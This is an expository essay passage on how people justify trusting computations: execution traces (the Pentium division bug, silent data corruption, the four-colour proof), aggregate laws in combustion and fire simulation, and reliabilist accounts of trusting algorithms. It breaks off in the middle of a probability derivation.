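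Creel's second example is risk scores like those of COMPAS. These scores often use a defendant's earlier arrests, so if police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the scores are biased too. Run transparency includes knowledge of the input data, but a trace would contain only an entry such as "three earlier arrests". To notice the bias, a defendant would have to know why the police made those arrests, which happened long before the run.

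In a third case, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, calculated the same quantity with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. The results differed, which led them to coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. This supports Creel's warning about silent errors in respected software. It also supports her opponents a little, since the scientists first noticed the problem by comparing the two programs' outputs, which people can do with black boxes.

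### The Pentium: a sound method and a faulty table

Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gives 1.33382. The Pentium, a processor that Intel released in 1993, gave 1.33374. In *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, Coe (1994) described how he exposed the error by multiplying the quotient by 3,145,727, which should have returned 4,195,835 but gave a result 256 too low. The introduction to Coe's *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug* describes the same test on a cheap pocket calculator, where the result was only 0.2 too low because of ordinary rounding.

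The Pentium divides one digit at a time, much as schoolchildren do, but in base 4 and with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Negative digits let it correct a guess that was slightly too high. In decimal, someone dividing 87 by 3 could start with three tens, which is too many, and then add a digit of minus one to get 30 − 1 = 29. Because a guess need not be exact, the chip can look up each digit in a table using only the leading digits of the divisor and of what remains to be divided.

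With p for the current remainder, d for the divisor and q for the digit, each step works out

next p = 4(p − qd)

Edelman (1997) proves in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* that this method gives the correct quotient as long as the remainder p stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3. When p is just below the upper limit, the correct digit is 2, and the next remainder is just below 4(8/3 − 2)d, which is 8d/3 again. In five places near this limit, the Pentium's table held 0 instead of 2. With a digit of 0, the next remainder was almost 32d/3, four times the limit, and no later digits could correct the error.

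Intel blamed a script that had left out five entries while copying the table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) disputes this, based on its author's examination of the chip's transistors under a microscope. Sixteen entries were missing, eleven of them harmless, and a mathematical mistake about the table's boundary would leave out those sixteen.

The case supports watching runs less than it first appears to. The table was part of the chip's design, and it was wrong in the same way in every run. Someone could have found the fault without running any divisions, by comparing each entry with Edelman's limit. In Creel's terms, people understood the algorithm but not how the chip implemented it.

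Even so, people discovered the fault by running the chip. Intel's testers found it in 1994. That October the mathematician Thomas Nicely, who was working on prime numbers, found that three Pentiums gave the wrong value for 1/824633702441 while his older computers gave the right one. Coe then used a list of wrong answers to work out the division method Intel had built into the chip. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, compares the errors to the scattered particles from which physicists infer the structure of matter.

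Pratt also explains how careful testers can miss such a fault. If they believe that no division will ever reach a certain table entry, they won't write a test for it. Random tests are more likely to find this fault, although they were nearly useless with quicksort. About one random division in nine billion went wrong, which Pratt equates to one in 75 minutes of continuous dividing. A tester who ran random divisions for just under four hours would have had a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one error, but would have needed correct answers from another source to notice it.

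How much the fault mattered depended on which numbers people divided. Intel estimated that a typical user would meet an error once in 27,000 years, whereas IBM, which sold a competing processor, suggested it would happen every few days. Pratt subtracted a millionth from small whole numbers before dividing them, and about one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. Nobody could settle the disagreement from the table alone. Intel eventually replaced the chips for everyone who asked, at a cost of $475 million.

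### Processors that go wrong in silence

Anyone with a faulty Pentium could reproduce the error at will, but operators of large data centres now face chips that get the same calculation wrong only some of the time. When the program finishes normally and nothing signals that its output is wrong, engineers call the error silent data corruption.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1 in 1,000 chips in Google's data centres has a manufacturing defect that can silently corrupt data. A defective chip may still run a program correctly most of the time, because its temperature, voltage and internal state vary from run to run. In tests of processors known to be faulty, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days.

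These errors are hard to trace. A chip may run for billions of cycles between an error and its first symptom, and Mitra and colleagues consider it impractical to follow the calculation back that far. The errors are also hard to reproduce. Google sent some suspect chips back to their manufacturers, who could not reproduce any fault in 36 per cent of them, partly because they could not run Google's full workloads.

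A software log may not help either. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) explains that the hardware raises no exception and leaves no error report. The log just contains the wrong number. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre graphics processor. Only 1.01 per cent of the silent corruptions produced infinity or "not a number", the values that would most obviously alert a programmer. The test programs were small, so the figure may differ for real workloads, but a reader of logs should not expect a wrong number to look odd.

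A person can therefore have a complete trace of the software and still not know what the machine did. Redundant calculations are a better way to detect the machine's errors. When a program multiplies two tables of numbers, for example, it can add a row of column totals to the first table. The last row of the product should then contain the totals of the other rows, and if it doesn't, the calculation went wrong. Such checks cover only the calculations for which programmers have written them. For one type of server, Google found 10 per cent of the defective machines through checks built into its services, and 49 per cent by searching its records of the machines' behaviour for known warning signs and suspicious events.

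### The four-colour proof: checking the program instead of the steps

In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They reduced the problem to 1,834 graphs, or networks of points and lines, and a computer spent more than a month checking them. No mathematician can follow all those steps. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) reports that there is still no proof that people can check without a computer.

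The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians know the four-color theorem only in the way they know the result of an experiment, because they have to assume that carefully written programs reliably give true answers, which pure reasoning can't establish. Tyler Burge disagreed. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma this morning will use it this afternoon without first testing her memory or citing it as evidence. Her grounds are the reasoning she remembers. Burge held that Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, because it carried out reasoning they understood. He thought they were entitled to believe the result unless they had reason to think the machine had malfunctioned.

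Duede and Davey agree with Burge. They note that the algorithm and the code were both transparent, even though the run was too long to follow. They contrast this with a mathematical genius who is always right but whose reasoning nobody can understand. Her record gives others a reason to believe her, but Duede and Davey think it does not give those people mathematical knowledge.

Whether the knowledge counts as empirical matters less to someone who only wants to know if the theorem is true, because on either account the program must be correct and the machine must have run it properly. Today's figures give a rough idea of the risk of a machine error. If one chip in 1,000 is defective and a defective chip errs once in 51 days, a month of calculation on a randomly chosen chip has about a one in 2,200 chance of containing a silent error. Repeating the calculation on another machine would greatly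 reduce the risk, unless both machines had the same fault, as Nicely's three Pentiums did when they all gave the same wrong answer.

Checking the program and repeating the run can replace reading through the steps, and may well be safer. A person who spent years reading through the cases would make mistakes too, and Pratt warns that proofs checked by hand create false confidence. The method works because every step follows the same known rule, but it would not help someone who wanted to know what happened at a particular step.

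### Why engineers measure what they could try to deduce

Nelson Elhage believes that a determined person can answer almost any question about a computer, but he has also described wasting a great deal of time trying to do so on some systems. He worked for years on infrastructure at the payments company Stripe, where many machines exchange messages and any of them may fail. When a database crashed, he spent long hours reading unfamiliar code and searching logs to find the cause. He found some faults this way but gave up on many others.

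One obstacle was the amount of code, most of which other organisations had written. Another was timing. If two programs each send ten messages to a third, the messages can arrive in 184,756 different orders, even if each sender's messages stay in sequence. With three senders, the number exceeds five trillion. An engineer who knows every program's rules still can't deduce which order occurred on Tuesday afternoon. An invariant could cover all the orders, but it wouldn't identify which of them caused the crash.

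In large systems that grow quickly, there may be no such invariant. Elhage discusses the engineer Will Larson's description of what programmers call a "big ball of mud". The design document may specify that every change to the data passes through one permanent log. Then one team bypasses the log to save time, and two others get an exception to meet a launch date. Anyone who reasons from the document will reach false conclusions. Elhage still finds design descriptions useful for forming hypotheses, but insists on testing those hypotheses against the running system.

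Engineers have three main ways to follow what a running system does. They can read logs, which record individual events, collect metrics, such as the number of failures per minute, and add instrumentation, which is new code that records something not recorded before. Elhage describes a programmer who reads in a code comment that a certain case can never happen. Instead of trying to prove it, the programmer adds a line that logs the case if it occurs, then waits to see whether it does.

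| Question about the market-making program | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did it quote 49.96 at 10:03:17? | A log of the price and stock it used, with the time each arrived |
| Has it become slower since last month? | A metric of its response times |
| Does the exchange ever fill an order after the program has tried to cancel it? | An added line that records each such case |

A metric can hide the event someone is looking for. If 990 messages take one millisecond and ten take 500, the average is about six milliseconds, which is not close to any of the actual times. New instrumentation helps only with later runs. If nobody recorded when the price arrived on the day of the loss, adding a log line tomorrow won't recover that time.

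Engineers sometimes do best to leave a failure unexplained. Elhage came to think that his time at Stripe was usually better spent making the whole system survive a crashed database, for example by having programs stop waiting for it and try another machine. He could still investigate the crash if it kept happening.

### Where traces fall short

A complete record of a run can be useless because it contains so much detail. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have "a mountain of computer tape" and no obvious way to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. To search a trace, a person needs to know which patterns matter, and that knowledge has to come from outside the trace.

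Recording more data about a run doesn't always help find an error, even in a small program. Elhage once wrote about 200 lines of code to train a neural network to play the video game Pong. Training went well for a while, then collapsed. On and off for months, he recorded more and more of the network's internal numbers, hoping to catch the moment when training first went wrong. He eventually found the cause mostly by accident. The code that fed images to the network had an ordinary bug that put it off by one frame.

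Recording a run can also change it. Suppose that one part of the market maker updates the stock 20 microseconds after a purchase, while another part reads the stock after 10 microseconds and quotes from the old figure. A programmer who suspects this adds a line that makes the second part write a log entry before it reads the stock. Writing the entry takes 30 microseconds, so the second part now reads the stock after 40 microseconds and gets the new figure. The fault disappears while the line is there and may return when she removes it. Programmers call such a fault a "heisenbug", after the physicist Werner Heisenberg.

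A trace covers only one path through a program. For this reason, Creel objects to definitions that call a system transparent if someone can step from an input to its output. In many programs, the easiest path to follow ends immediately in an error message, and a person who has traced it knows almost nothing about the rest of the program. Collecting more traces helps but can still miss a rare error. A faulty Pentium could produce billions of correct quotients before it produced a wrong one.

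### What a trace entitles someone to claim

Traces are most useful for explaining past events, such as a wrong quote caused by a late price. Investigators depend on them to reconstruct market crashes.

A trace helps the operator decide whether to accept an output by confirming that the program used current data, but it cannot confirm that the processor calculated correctly. Multiplying the quotient by the divisor is a quicker and more convincing check on a division than reading any log.

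Many traces together are a good basis for predicting usual behaviour while conditions stay roughly the same, but predicting a single run still requires that run's inputs.

A single trace can refute a claim that something never happens, though traces can rarely prove such a claim. If the designer says that the stock cannot exceed 1,000 shares, one reliable log entry of 1,100 proves her wrong.

To intervene in time, people have to watch the program while it runs, but they may need to see very little of what it does. An operator who watches only the number of shares the firm owns can switch the program off at 9,000 without having read its code. If she waits for the log the next morning, the firm may already own far more.

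Records can help establish responsibility by showing what people could see at the time. If the stock on the operator's screen passed 10,000 at 10:15 and she let the program trade until 10:40, she cannot say she had no way of knowing.

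## Combustion: knowing the whole without tracking the parts

An operator who watches only the market maker's stock ignores nearly everything the program does, but she can still switch it off in time. People who work with gases ignore far more. They don't know where any one molecule in a hot cylinder is, and they don't need to, because the laws governing temperature and pressure don't refer to individual molecules. Both are aggregate quantities, which describe the whole without specifying the state of each part.

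*Laws of individuals, laws of masses* (2020) explains that physicists describe a single electron or atom with one kind of law, and enormous numbers of them with statistical laws that don't require tracking each one. It treats the statistical laws as a concession to human limits, and suggests that a being with unlimited intelligence could do without them. American Scientist's *Approximating Reality* (2023) gives what seems the better account, in which these laws have a larger role. It argues, much as Weinberg does in his remark about the glass of water, that simulating every molecule in the ocean would not by itself explain the waves.

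### From one equation to 325

Schoolchildren learn that methane burns like this:

CH₄ + 2 O₂ → CO₂ + 2 H₂O

The equation correctly gives what goes in and what comes out when there is plenty of oxygen, but it does not describe how the methane burns. Methane is the simplest fuel of its kind, but Bart Merci, a combustion scientist at Ghent University, explains in Fire Science Show's *Modelling turbulent combustion in fire CFD with Bart Merci* (2026) that the reaction passes through a few tens of short-lived fragments called radicals, which react with almost anything they meet.

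Chemists write down the intermediate steps as a "mechanism", a list of substances and reactions with a rate for each reaction. *Methane/air combustion*, a guide from the French scientific computing centre CERFACS, calls GRI-Mech 3.0 probably the most famous mechanism for methane and air. It has 53 species (kinds of molecule, atom or fragment) and 325 reactions. Smith, Golden and colleagues, who made it, wrote in *Optimized Kinetics Mechanism and Calculator for Natural Gas Combustion* that they wanted engineers with no expertise in reaction rates to be able to use it.

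The whole list fits in a text file, Cantera's *gri30.yaml* (2019). Here is one route a carbon atom can take through it from methane to carbon dioxide.

| Number in the list | Reaction | Where the carbon is now |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | CH₄ + OH → CH₃ + H₂O | Methyl radical |
| 10 | CH₃ + O → CH₂O + H | Formaldehyde |
| 101 | CH₂O + OH → HCO + H₂O | Formyl radical |
| 100 | HCO + OH → CO + H₂O | Carbon monoxide |
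| 99 | CO + OH → CO₂ + H | Carbon dioxide |

Together, the five steps use up five radicals (four OH and one O) and produce only two (both H), so other reactions have to supply the rest. An important one is reaction 38, H + O₂ → O + OH, which turns one radical into two.

How many of the 325 reactions a person needs depends on what they want to predict. According to CERFACS, a scheme with two reactions and six species correctly predicts how fast a smooth flame advances over a wide range of temperatures and pressures, but not how the mixture ignites. A scheme with one reaction doesn't predict even the flame's temperature very well. *Adiabatic Flame Temperatures for Oxy-Methane, Oxy-Hydrogen, Air-Methane, and Air-Hydrogen Stoichiometric Combustion* (2025) explains that the predicted temperature should be too high, because a detailed mechanism leaves some carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in the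 hot gas, which makes the flame cooler than if everything burned completely.

Detailed models also take a lot of computation. In the simulations described in *High-resolution numerical simulations of turbulent non-catalytic reverse water gas shift* (2026), GRI-Mech 3.0 needs time steps of two billionths of a second, so simulating one second of burning would take 500 million steps. Niemeyer and Sung (2014), in *Reduced chemistry for a gasoline surrogate valid at engine-relevant conditions*, started from a gasoline mechanism with 1,388 species and 5,933 reactions, far too large for practical engine simulations. They cut it to 79 species for high-temperature conditions, and the results stayed within or near 10 per cent of the full mechanism's.

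The five lines of the market maker's source code are its design, whereas a mechanism such as GRI-Mech 3.0 is people's best reconstruction of the chemistry, and they keep revising it. CERFACS still offers the previous version, partly because 3.0 may predict too much nitric oxide. A more recent mechanism, FFCM-2, has 96 species and 1,054 reactions. According to *Kinetic versus refill-zone uncertainty* (2026), it includes a radical, CH₃O₂, that GRI-Mech 3.0 lacks.

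### The rate of a single reaction

Each ordinary reaction in the file comes with three numbers, which go into the Arrhenius law:

k = A · Tᵇ · e^(−E/RT)

k is the rate constant. For a reaction between two substances, multiplying k by both concentrations gives the amount that reacts per second per unit volume. T is the temperature in kelvins, E is the activation energy, roughly the energy that colliding molecules need in order to react, and R is the gas constant, 1.987 calories per mole per kelvin. The last factor, e^(−E/RT), is roughly the fraction of collisions with enough energy. A sets the scale, which depends on how often molecules collide and how often they meet at a suitable angle, and b adjusts that scale for temperature.

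For reaction 38, the file gives A = 2.65 × 10¹⁶, b = −0.6707 and E = 17,041 calories per mole.

| Temperature | e^(−E/RT) | k (cm³ per mole per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.00019, or 1 in 5,300 | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2,000 K | 0.0137, or 1 in 73 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

Doubling the temperature makes the reaction about 46 times faster, which is why a hot flame keeps itself going and a little cooling can put it out.

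The Arrhenius law gives the reaction rate for a population of molecules at a given temperature, but it cannot predict whether two particular molecules will react when they collide. So even a chemist who knows all 325 reactions is not tracking individual molecules.

### Why averages settle

A half-litre cylinder of air at room temperature and pressure holds about 1.2 × 10²² molecules. A typical molecule's energy differs from the average by about 80 per cent, yet the average hardly varies, for a reason that can be shown with a little algebra.

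Take two molecules whose energies differ from the expected value by a and b. The square of their combined deviation is

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

If the molecules are independent, then b is no more likely to be positive when a is positive than when a is negative. The term 2ab is positive as much as it is negative and averages to zero. Only the squares remain, so if each molecule's average squared deviation is σ², the pair's is 2σ². For N molecules it is Nσ², and the typical deviation of the total is the square root of that, √N × σ. Dividing by N gives the typical deviation of the average:

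σ / √N

The average energy of a group of molecules varies less as the group grows, in proportion to the square root of the number of molecules. The average for 100 molecules varies a tenth as much as the energy of a single molecule, and the average for 10,000 varies a hundredth as much. The square root of 1.2 × 10²², the number of molecules in the cylinder, is about 1.1 × 10¹¹, so independent variation changes their average energy by roughly one part in 10¹¹. At 25 °C, that is equivalent to about two billionths of a degree.

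This argument depends on the term 2ab averaging to zero. Suppose instead that every pair of molecules had a correlation of 0.01, a tendency to deviate together too slight to notice in any one pair. There are so many pairs that the average over 10²² molecules would vary by a tenth of σ, as much as the average over 100 independent molecules, and adding more molecules would not reduce the variation.

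Real molecules collide constantly, so they affect each other. The rule still holds because, in a gas at rest, each molecule's energy is nearly independent of the energy of almost all the others.

### Engine cycles that should be identical

Even at a steady setting, an engine's combustion varies from cycle to cycle. *Using large-eddy simulation and multivariate analysis to understand the sources of combustion* (Truffin, Angelberger and colleagues, 2015) reports that engineers commonly accept a variation of up to about 5 per cent in the work done per cycle (the standard deviation divided by the mean). In one research engine, the highest pressure in the cylinder varied by 3.5 per cent at a stable setting and by 12.8 per cent at an unstable one. If independent molecules were the only source of variation, each cycle would repeat to about ten decimal places. Even the 3.5 per cent variation is more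 than a billion times what the square-root rule gives for independent molecules.

The amount of gas in the cylinder explains little of this variation. When Truffin and colleagues' test engine ran on a thin fuel mixture, the measured mass of trapped gas varied by only 0.3 per cent. Their simulations suggest that the motion of the gas near the spark plug matters more. In a slow cycle, the gas moved upwards and held the early flame in the recess around the plug. In a fast cycle with nearly the same contents, the flow carried the flame out into the chamber. They also simulated six consecutive cycles with a diluted mixture. By the time the crankshaft had turned 35 degrees after the spark, the flame had filled about 25 per cent of the chamber in the fastest cycle and about 12 per cent in the slowest.

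Measurements in a gasoline engine suggest the same. In *Investigation of In-Cylinder Cycle-to-Cycle Variation Using PIV, LIF and RANS Simulation* (2026), early combustion had almost no correlation with the speed at which the mixture would burn in smooth flow, which depends on its chemistry, but correlated moderately with its burning speed in turbulent flow. The flow also varies when there is no flame to disturb it. *Flow-pattern switching in a Motored Spark Ignition Engine* (2014) examines this variation in an engine turned by a motor, and considers small differences in pressure, valve position and speed as possible triggers.

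The square-root rule doesn't hold for the molecules in a turbulent gas because turbulence makes them move together. A swirl of gas, or eddy, may carry a sizeable share of the cylinder's contents in one direction. As an invented example, suppose the outcome depended equally on ten independent eddies, each varying by 10 per cent. The outcome would then vary by 10/√10, or about 3 per cent, because the number that matters is the ten eddies rather than the 10²² molecules.

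Truffin and colleagues explain that many engine simulations calculate only a "statistically most probable" cycle. This works while variation between cycles is small, but when it is large, the fuel use and emissions of many real cycles may differ substantially from the prediction. For example, these simulations miss the unburnt fuel released by a misfire, because the most probable cycle never misfires.

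### Eddies too small to calculate

The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, cover eddies of every size, so in principle a computer could follow them all. Randy McDermott, who helps develop fire-simulation software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says in Fire Science Show's *Fire Fundamentals pt. 16* (2025) that the largest eddies in a fire are about as wide as the base of the plume and the smallest are about a millimetre or less.

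A simulation divides space into cells and calculates one set of values for each. Merci puts a realistic fire-safety calculation at around a million cells, each perhaps 20 centimetres across, enough for a hall 40 metres long, 40 wide and 5 high. With one-millimetre cells, the same hall would need eight trillion. The time steps would also have to be about 200 times shorter, to keep gas from jumping across several cells at once. The work would grow by a factor of 1.6 billion, so a calculation that now takes a day would take more than four million years on the same computer.

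Engineers therefore calculate some of the turbulence and replace the rest with a formula. In "large-eddy simulation", the computer calculates the motion of the big eddies and uses a turbulence model to estimate the average effect of those too small for the cells. The model commonly treats the gas as more viscous than it is, so that the big eddies lose energy about as fast as they would by breaking up into small ones. An older approach calculates only the average flow and models the effect of eddies of every size.

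Merci prefers to calculate the big eddies in fires because they draw in the air that feeds the flames and depend on the particular room. No single formula for them would suit every building. As eddies break up, they lose the features that depend on where they formed, so small eddies in a car park look much like small eddies in a theatre. A formula for the average effect of small eddies can therefore work in both places.

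Even a good simulation of this kind does not forecast a particular fire. McDermott distinguishes between predicting averages, such as the mean height of the flames, and predicting one course of events, such as whether a hurricane will turn left or right. He puts the spread of fire between compartments in the second, harder category.

### "Mixed is burnt"

Fire engineers simplify the chemistry as drastically as they simplify the flow. They often assume that "mixed is burnt", as Merci puts it, meaning that reactions are infinitely fast and fuel and oxygen turn into carbon dioxide and water the moment they meet.

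In a well-ventilated fire, this is reasonable because the gases take much longer to mix than to react. If mixing took a tenth of a second and burning a thousandth, leaving out the burning time would make the total wrong by about 1 per cent. The engineer can ignore all 325 reactions and still learn where the flames will be and how much heat they will give off.

In an under-ventilated fire, the same assumption hides the main danger. Suppose that 200 molecules of methane meet 350 of oxygen, when complete burning would need 400. By the simple rule, 175 methane molecules burn completely and 25 are left over. But the same oxygen could also burn 100 of them to carbon dioxide and the other 100 only as far as carbon monoxide:

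100 CH₄ + 200 O₂ → 100 CO₂ + 200 H₂O

100 CH₄ + 150 O₂ → 100 CO + 200 H₂O

Both outcomes use all 350 oxygen molecules and conserve every atom. One contains no carbon monoxide and the other contains a lethal amount, but the overall equation can't determine which will occur. Merci adds that soot, extinction and flames that move through a building toward available oxygen are also hard to predict with models that assume infinitely fast chemistry.

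Engineers often get round this by specifying a "yield", the amount of soot or carbon monoxide the fire will produce for a given amount of fuel. The right yield is hard to find. Merci says published values differ by about a factor of ten between well-ventilated and under-ventilated conditions, so a one-megawatt fire in the middle of a shopping mall needs a different yield from a one-megawatt fire in a closet, even if the fuel is the same.

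Merci's group uses the detailed chemistry once, before the fire simulation starts. They compute how long a mixture takes to ignite at each temperature using the full mechanism, then adjust the Arrhenius parameters of two or three simplified reactions until these give almost the same delays. The simulation uses only the simplified reactions. The group has to repeat the fitting for every new fuel, and Merci says the models still need more testing in under-ventilated fires, where people need them most.

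### Too many parts, or too sensitive

A system can be hard to follow because it has too many parts or because small errors grow. People often confuse the two, though the remedies differ. A supermarket chain's sales for a year have many parts, but if a clerk enters one price a penny too high, the total is only a penny too high. Because the error doesn't grow, a faster computer is enough to handle all the sales.

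A system can be sensitive to its starting point without having many parts. One example is repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1, dropping the whole number in front of the decimal point each time. Starting from 0.300, the ninth result is 0.600. Starting from 0.301, it is 0.112. The initial difference of 0.001 doubles at every step, and after nine steps the two sequences no longer resemble each other. The arithmetic is simple, so computing power is not the obstacle to prediction.

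If errors double at a fixed interval, an error that starts at ε grows to ε × 2ⁿ after n intervals. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches some limit L, which happens when

n = log₂(L / ε)

Making the first measurement a thousand times finer adds log₂(1,000), or about ten intervals, to n, and making it a million times finer adds about twenty. If errors in a flow doubled every hundredth of a second, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by about a tenth of a second.

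Yet both sequences above average exactly 0.5 in the long run. The sensitivity prevents an accurate forecast of the ninth number but doesn't affect the average. Similarly, in a gas at rest, a tiny change in one molecule's path soon alters the paths of its neighbours, but not the pressure. In an engine, small differences can grow into different large eddies, which do change the pressure. A person therefore has to know whether small differences affect an aggregate before relying on it.

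An aggregate law or a bigger computer can help when a system has too many parts to track, but continued measurement usually helps more when the system is sensitive to small differences in its starting state. Weather forecasters start again from fresh observations several times a day because no single set of observations, however good, would keep a forecast accurate for two weeks.

### When the analogy carries over

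Nobody follows the molecules in a gas. People who conclude from this that nobody needs to follow the parts of some other system are relying on four conditions.

| Condition | How a gas at rest meets it | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| There are many parts | 10²² molecules in half a litre | A committee of five |
| The parts depend on each other only weakly | Collisions leave distant molecules unrelated | Houses in the same flooded valley |
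| People care only about aggregates | An engineer wants the pressure | A patient asks whether she herself will recover |
| The parts do not respond to being modelled | Molecules cannot read a forecast | People stay at home after hearing one |

Insurance shows how much the condition about dependence matters. An insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1 per cent chance of burning down in a year. If the fires are independent, it should expect about 100 claims, give or take ten. Now suppose it insures the same houses against a flood that comes one year in a hundred and destroys them all. The average alone can't distinguish the two policies, because the expected number of claims is still 100, but the actual number will be either none or 10,000.

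Epidemics test the condition about responding. American Scientist cites epidemic models as a success for aggregate laws, since they treat people in bulk and summarise much of what is unknown about a disease in one "reproduction number", the number of people each case infects. During the COVID-19 pandemic, this let epidemiologists study the spread without fully understanding the virus. Suppose the number is 1.5. After ten rounds of infection, 100 new cases per round would grow to about 5,800. But if people hear this forecast and cut their contacts by 40 per cent, the number falls to 0.9 and the 100 cases shrink to about 35. The forecast was sound when it was made, but it went wrong because people acted on it. A modeller can try to include the response, but then needs a law for how people react to models, which is much harder to find than a law for gases.

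Turbulent flow in an engine meets every condition except weak dependence, and that one failure is enough to make the engine's cycles differ from one another. Markets fit these conditions less well, because traders react to the same prices and to each other's forecasts.

### What aggregate laws are good for

Where the four conditions hold, aggregate laws are the best way to predict usual behaviour, and often the only practical one. They predict a single run just as well for a gas at rest, because one half-litre of air behaves like any other. But an engine's cycles differ by a few per cent, so the laws can predict the next cycle's pressure only to within that margin.

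Conservation laws can rule out some outcomes regardless of what happens inside the system. A cylinder can't release more energy than its contents hold, and combustion can't create carbon atoms. The same laws help people decide whether to accept a simulation's output, since a simulation that loses carbon atoms must be wrong, although one that conserves them may still get the amount of carbon monoxide wrong.

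An aggregate law can explain why the pressure rose when the fuel burned, but an investigator needs a record of how the gas was moving near the spark plug in a particular cycle to explain why that cycle was slow.

An operator may need only a temperature gauge and a simple law to intervene in time. In a sealed tank of gas, pressure rises in proportion to absolute temperature, so if she sees the temperature climb from 300 to 450 kelvins, she knows that the pressure has gone up by half. She can cool the tank before it bursts, without knowing what any molecule is doing.

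Nobody can reasonably blame an engineer for not knowing where a particular molecule went, but she could be blamed for using an equation that omits carbon monoxide to assess the risk of poisoning in a closed car park.

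## The case for a good record: trusting a system without insight into it

An engineer can ignore the individual molecules in a cylinder but still has to know the laws of temperature and pressure. Most people who use a lift or a pocket calculator don't know any such laws. They trust the machine because it has worked so far and because other people have used many like it without trouble. Some philosophers think roughly this kind of trust can be good enough for science too.

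A record here is a history of how often a system got things right. A firm could have twelve years of accounts for its trading program but no traces.

### Reliabilism about computers

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer need not know how the process works or be able to show that it is reliable. The philosopher Alvin Goldman compared such a process to an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck.

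Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this view to simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. They accept Humphreys's point that nobody can check all the steps of a typical simulation. Because scientists could hardly ever believe a result if they had to check every step first, Durán and Formanek drop that requirement. In their view, a scientist is justified in believing a result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time, and evidence of this can come from outside the run.

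Julian Newman argued that well-organised software is not opaque, because its separate modules let people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good organisation also hides things on purpose. Programmers use a ready-made sorting routine partly to avoid thinking about its steps. Their reply seems right about following a run of the program, but Newman may still be right that errors are easier to find in well-organised code.

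Durán and Formanek consider Goldman's version too lax for science because it does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Suppose a simulation of neighbourhood segregation is meant to start with households in random places, but its random-number generator produces a pattern. Nobody should trust the results, however good the rest of the program is. So a scientist who claims that a method is reliable has to give reasons, and these may depend on other methods whose reliability also has to be justified. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

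### Where the reliability comes from

Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, such as the flow equations in a fire simulation. Validation compares the program's results with measurements, such as how smoke rose in a real building.

Another source of trust is robustness, or agreement between models that make different assumptions. Researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented people individually, while the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the share of the population that fell ill was 5 to 10 per cent larger in the regional model. The researchers attributed this difference to the regional model's assumption that people mix evenly. The comparison gave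 them more reason to trust the date of the peak than the number of cases.

A technique's history, including its failures, also bears on whether to trust it, though Durán and Formanek warn that a method that has worked well in one field may fail in another. They consider expert knowledge rather weak support on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. Climate scientists have to rely on expert knowledge more than most, since they have too little data to validate their simulations fully.

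Of the grounds for trust in computational reliabilism, only a system's history of past use is a record in the everyday sense. Verifying a program requires somebody to read its code and understand its equations, which Creel would call structural transparency. Computational reliabilism does not require scientists to follow the run, but somebody still has to know a good deal about the design. A person who merely counted past successes would be taking a bigger risk than Durán and Formanek recommend.

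### From simulations to algorithms in general

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to algorithms of all kinds, including machine learning. Durán justifies an algorithm's output by "reliability indicators" outside the algorithm, whereas people who demand transparency, on his account, justify it by showing how the algorithm arrived at it. Some indicators concern technical performance, such as error rates and tests on unfamiliar data. Others concern whether the algorithm draws on accepted theories in its field, and whether other scientists have debated and replicated its results.

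One of Durán's examples is BenevolentAI, a system that searches medical papers and databases for links between drugs, genes and diseases. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. A defender of transparency would trace the links that led to this drug. Durán also considers what happened afterwards, when other doctors warned that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against viruses. The researchers largely accepted this concern for some patients, and further laboratory tests supported their original idea.

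Durán holds that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record", and he gives a case where a good score is not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs, some 730 of them showing people wanted for or convicted of crimes. It scored 0.954 on a common measure of accuracy, which means that, given one photograph of each kind, it would rate the criminal's higher about 95 times in 100. Durán takes the score, less strictly, to mean that the network classified about 95 per cent of faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

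Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably believe that a person is a criminal because the network classified him as one. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network contains nothing about either.

The face classifier is an awkward case for a reliabilist, because it seems to count as reliable if that means being usually right. Durán's best answer is that reliability means a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, which 1,850 photographs cannot establish. But looking inside the network might settle the matter sooner, for example if someone found that it was responding to the lighting in police photographs. Even if it is circular to justify an output by the functions that produced it, as Durán argues, those functions can still provide an excellent reason to reject the output.

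### What 3,000 clean runs show

How much a clean record is worth depends on its length. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. It succeeds on one run with probability 1 − p, and on n runs in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

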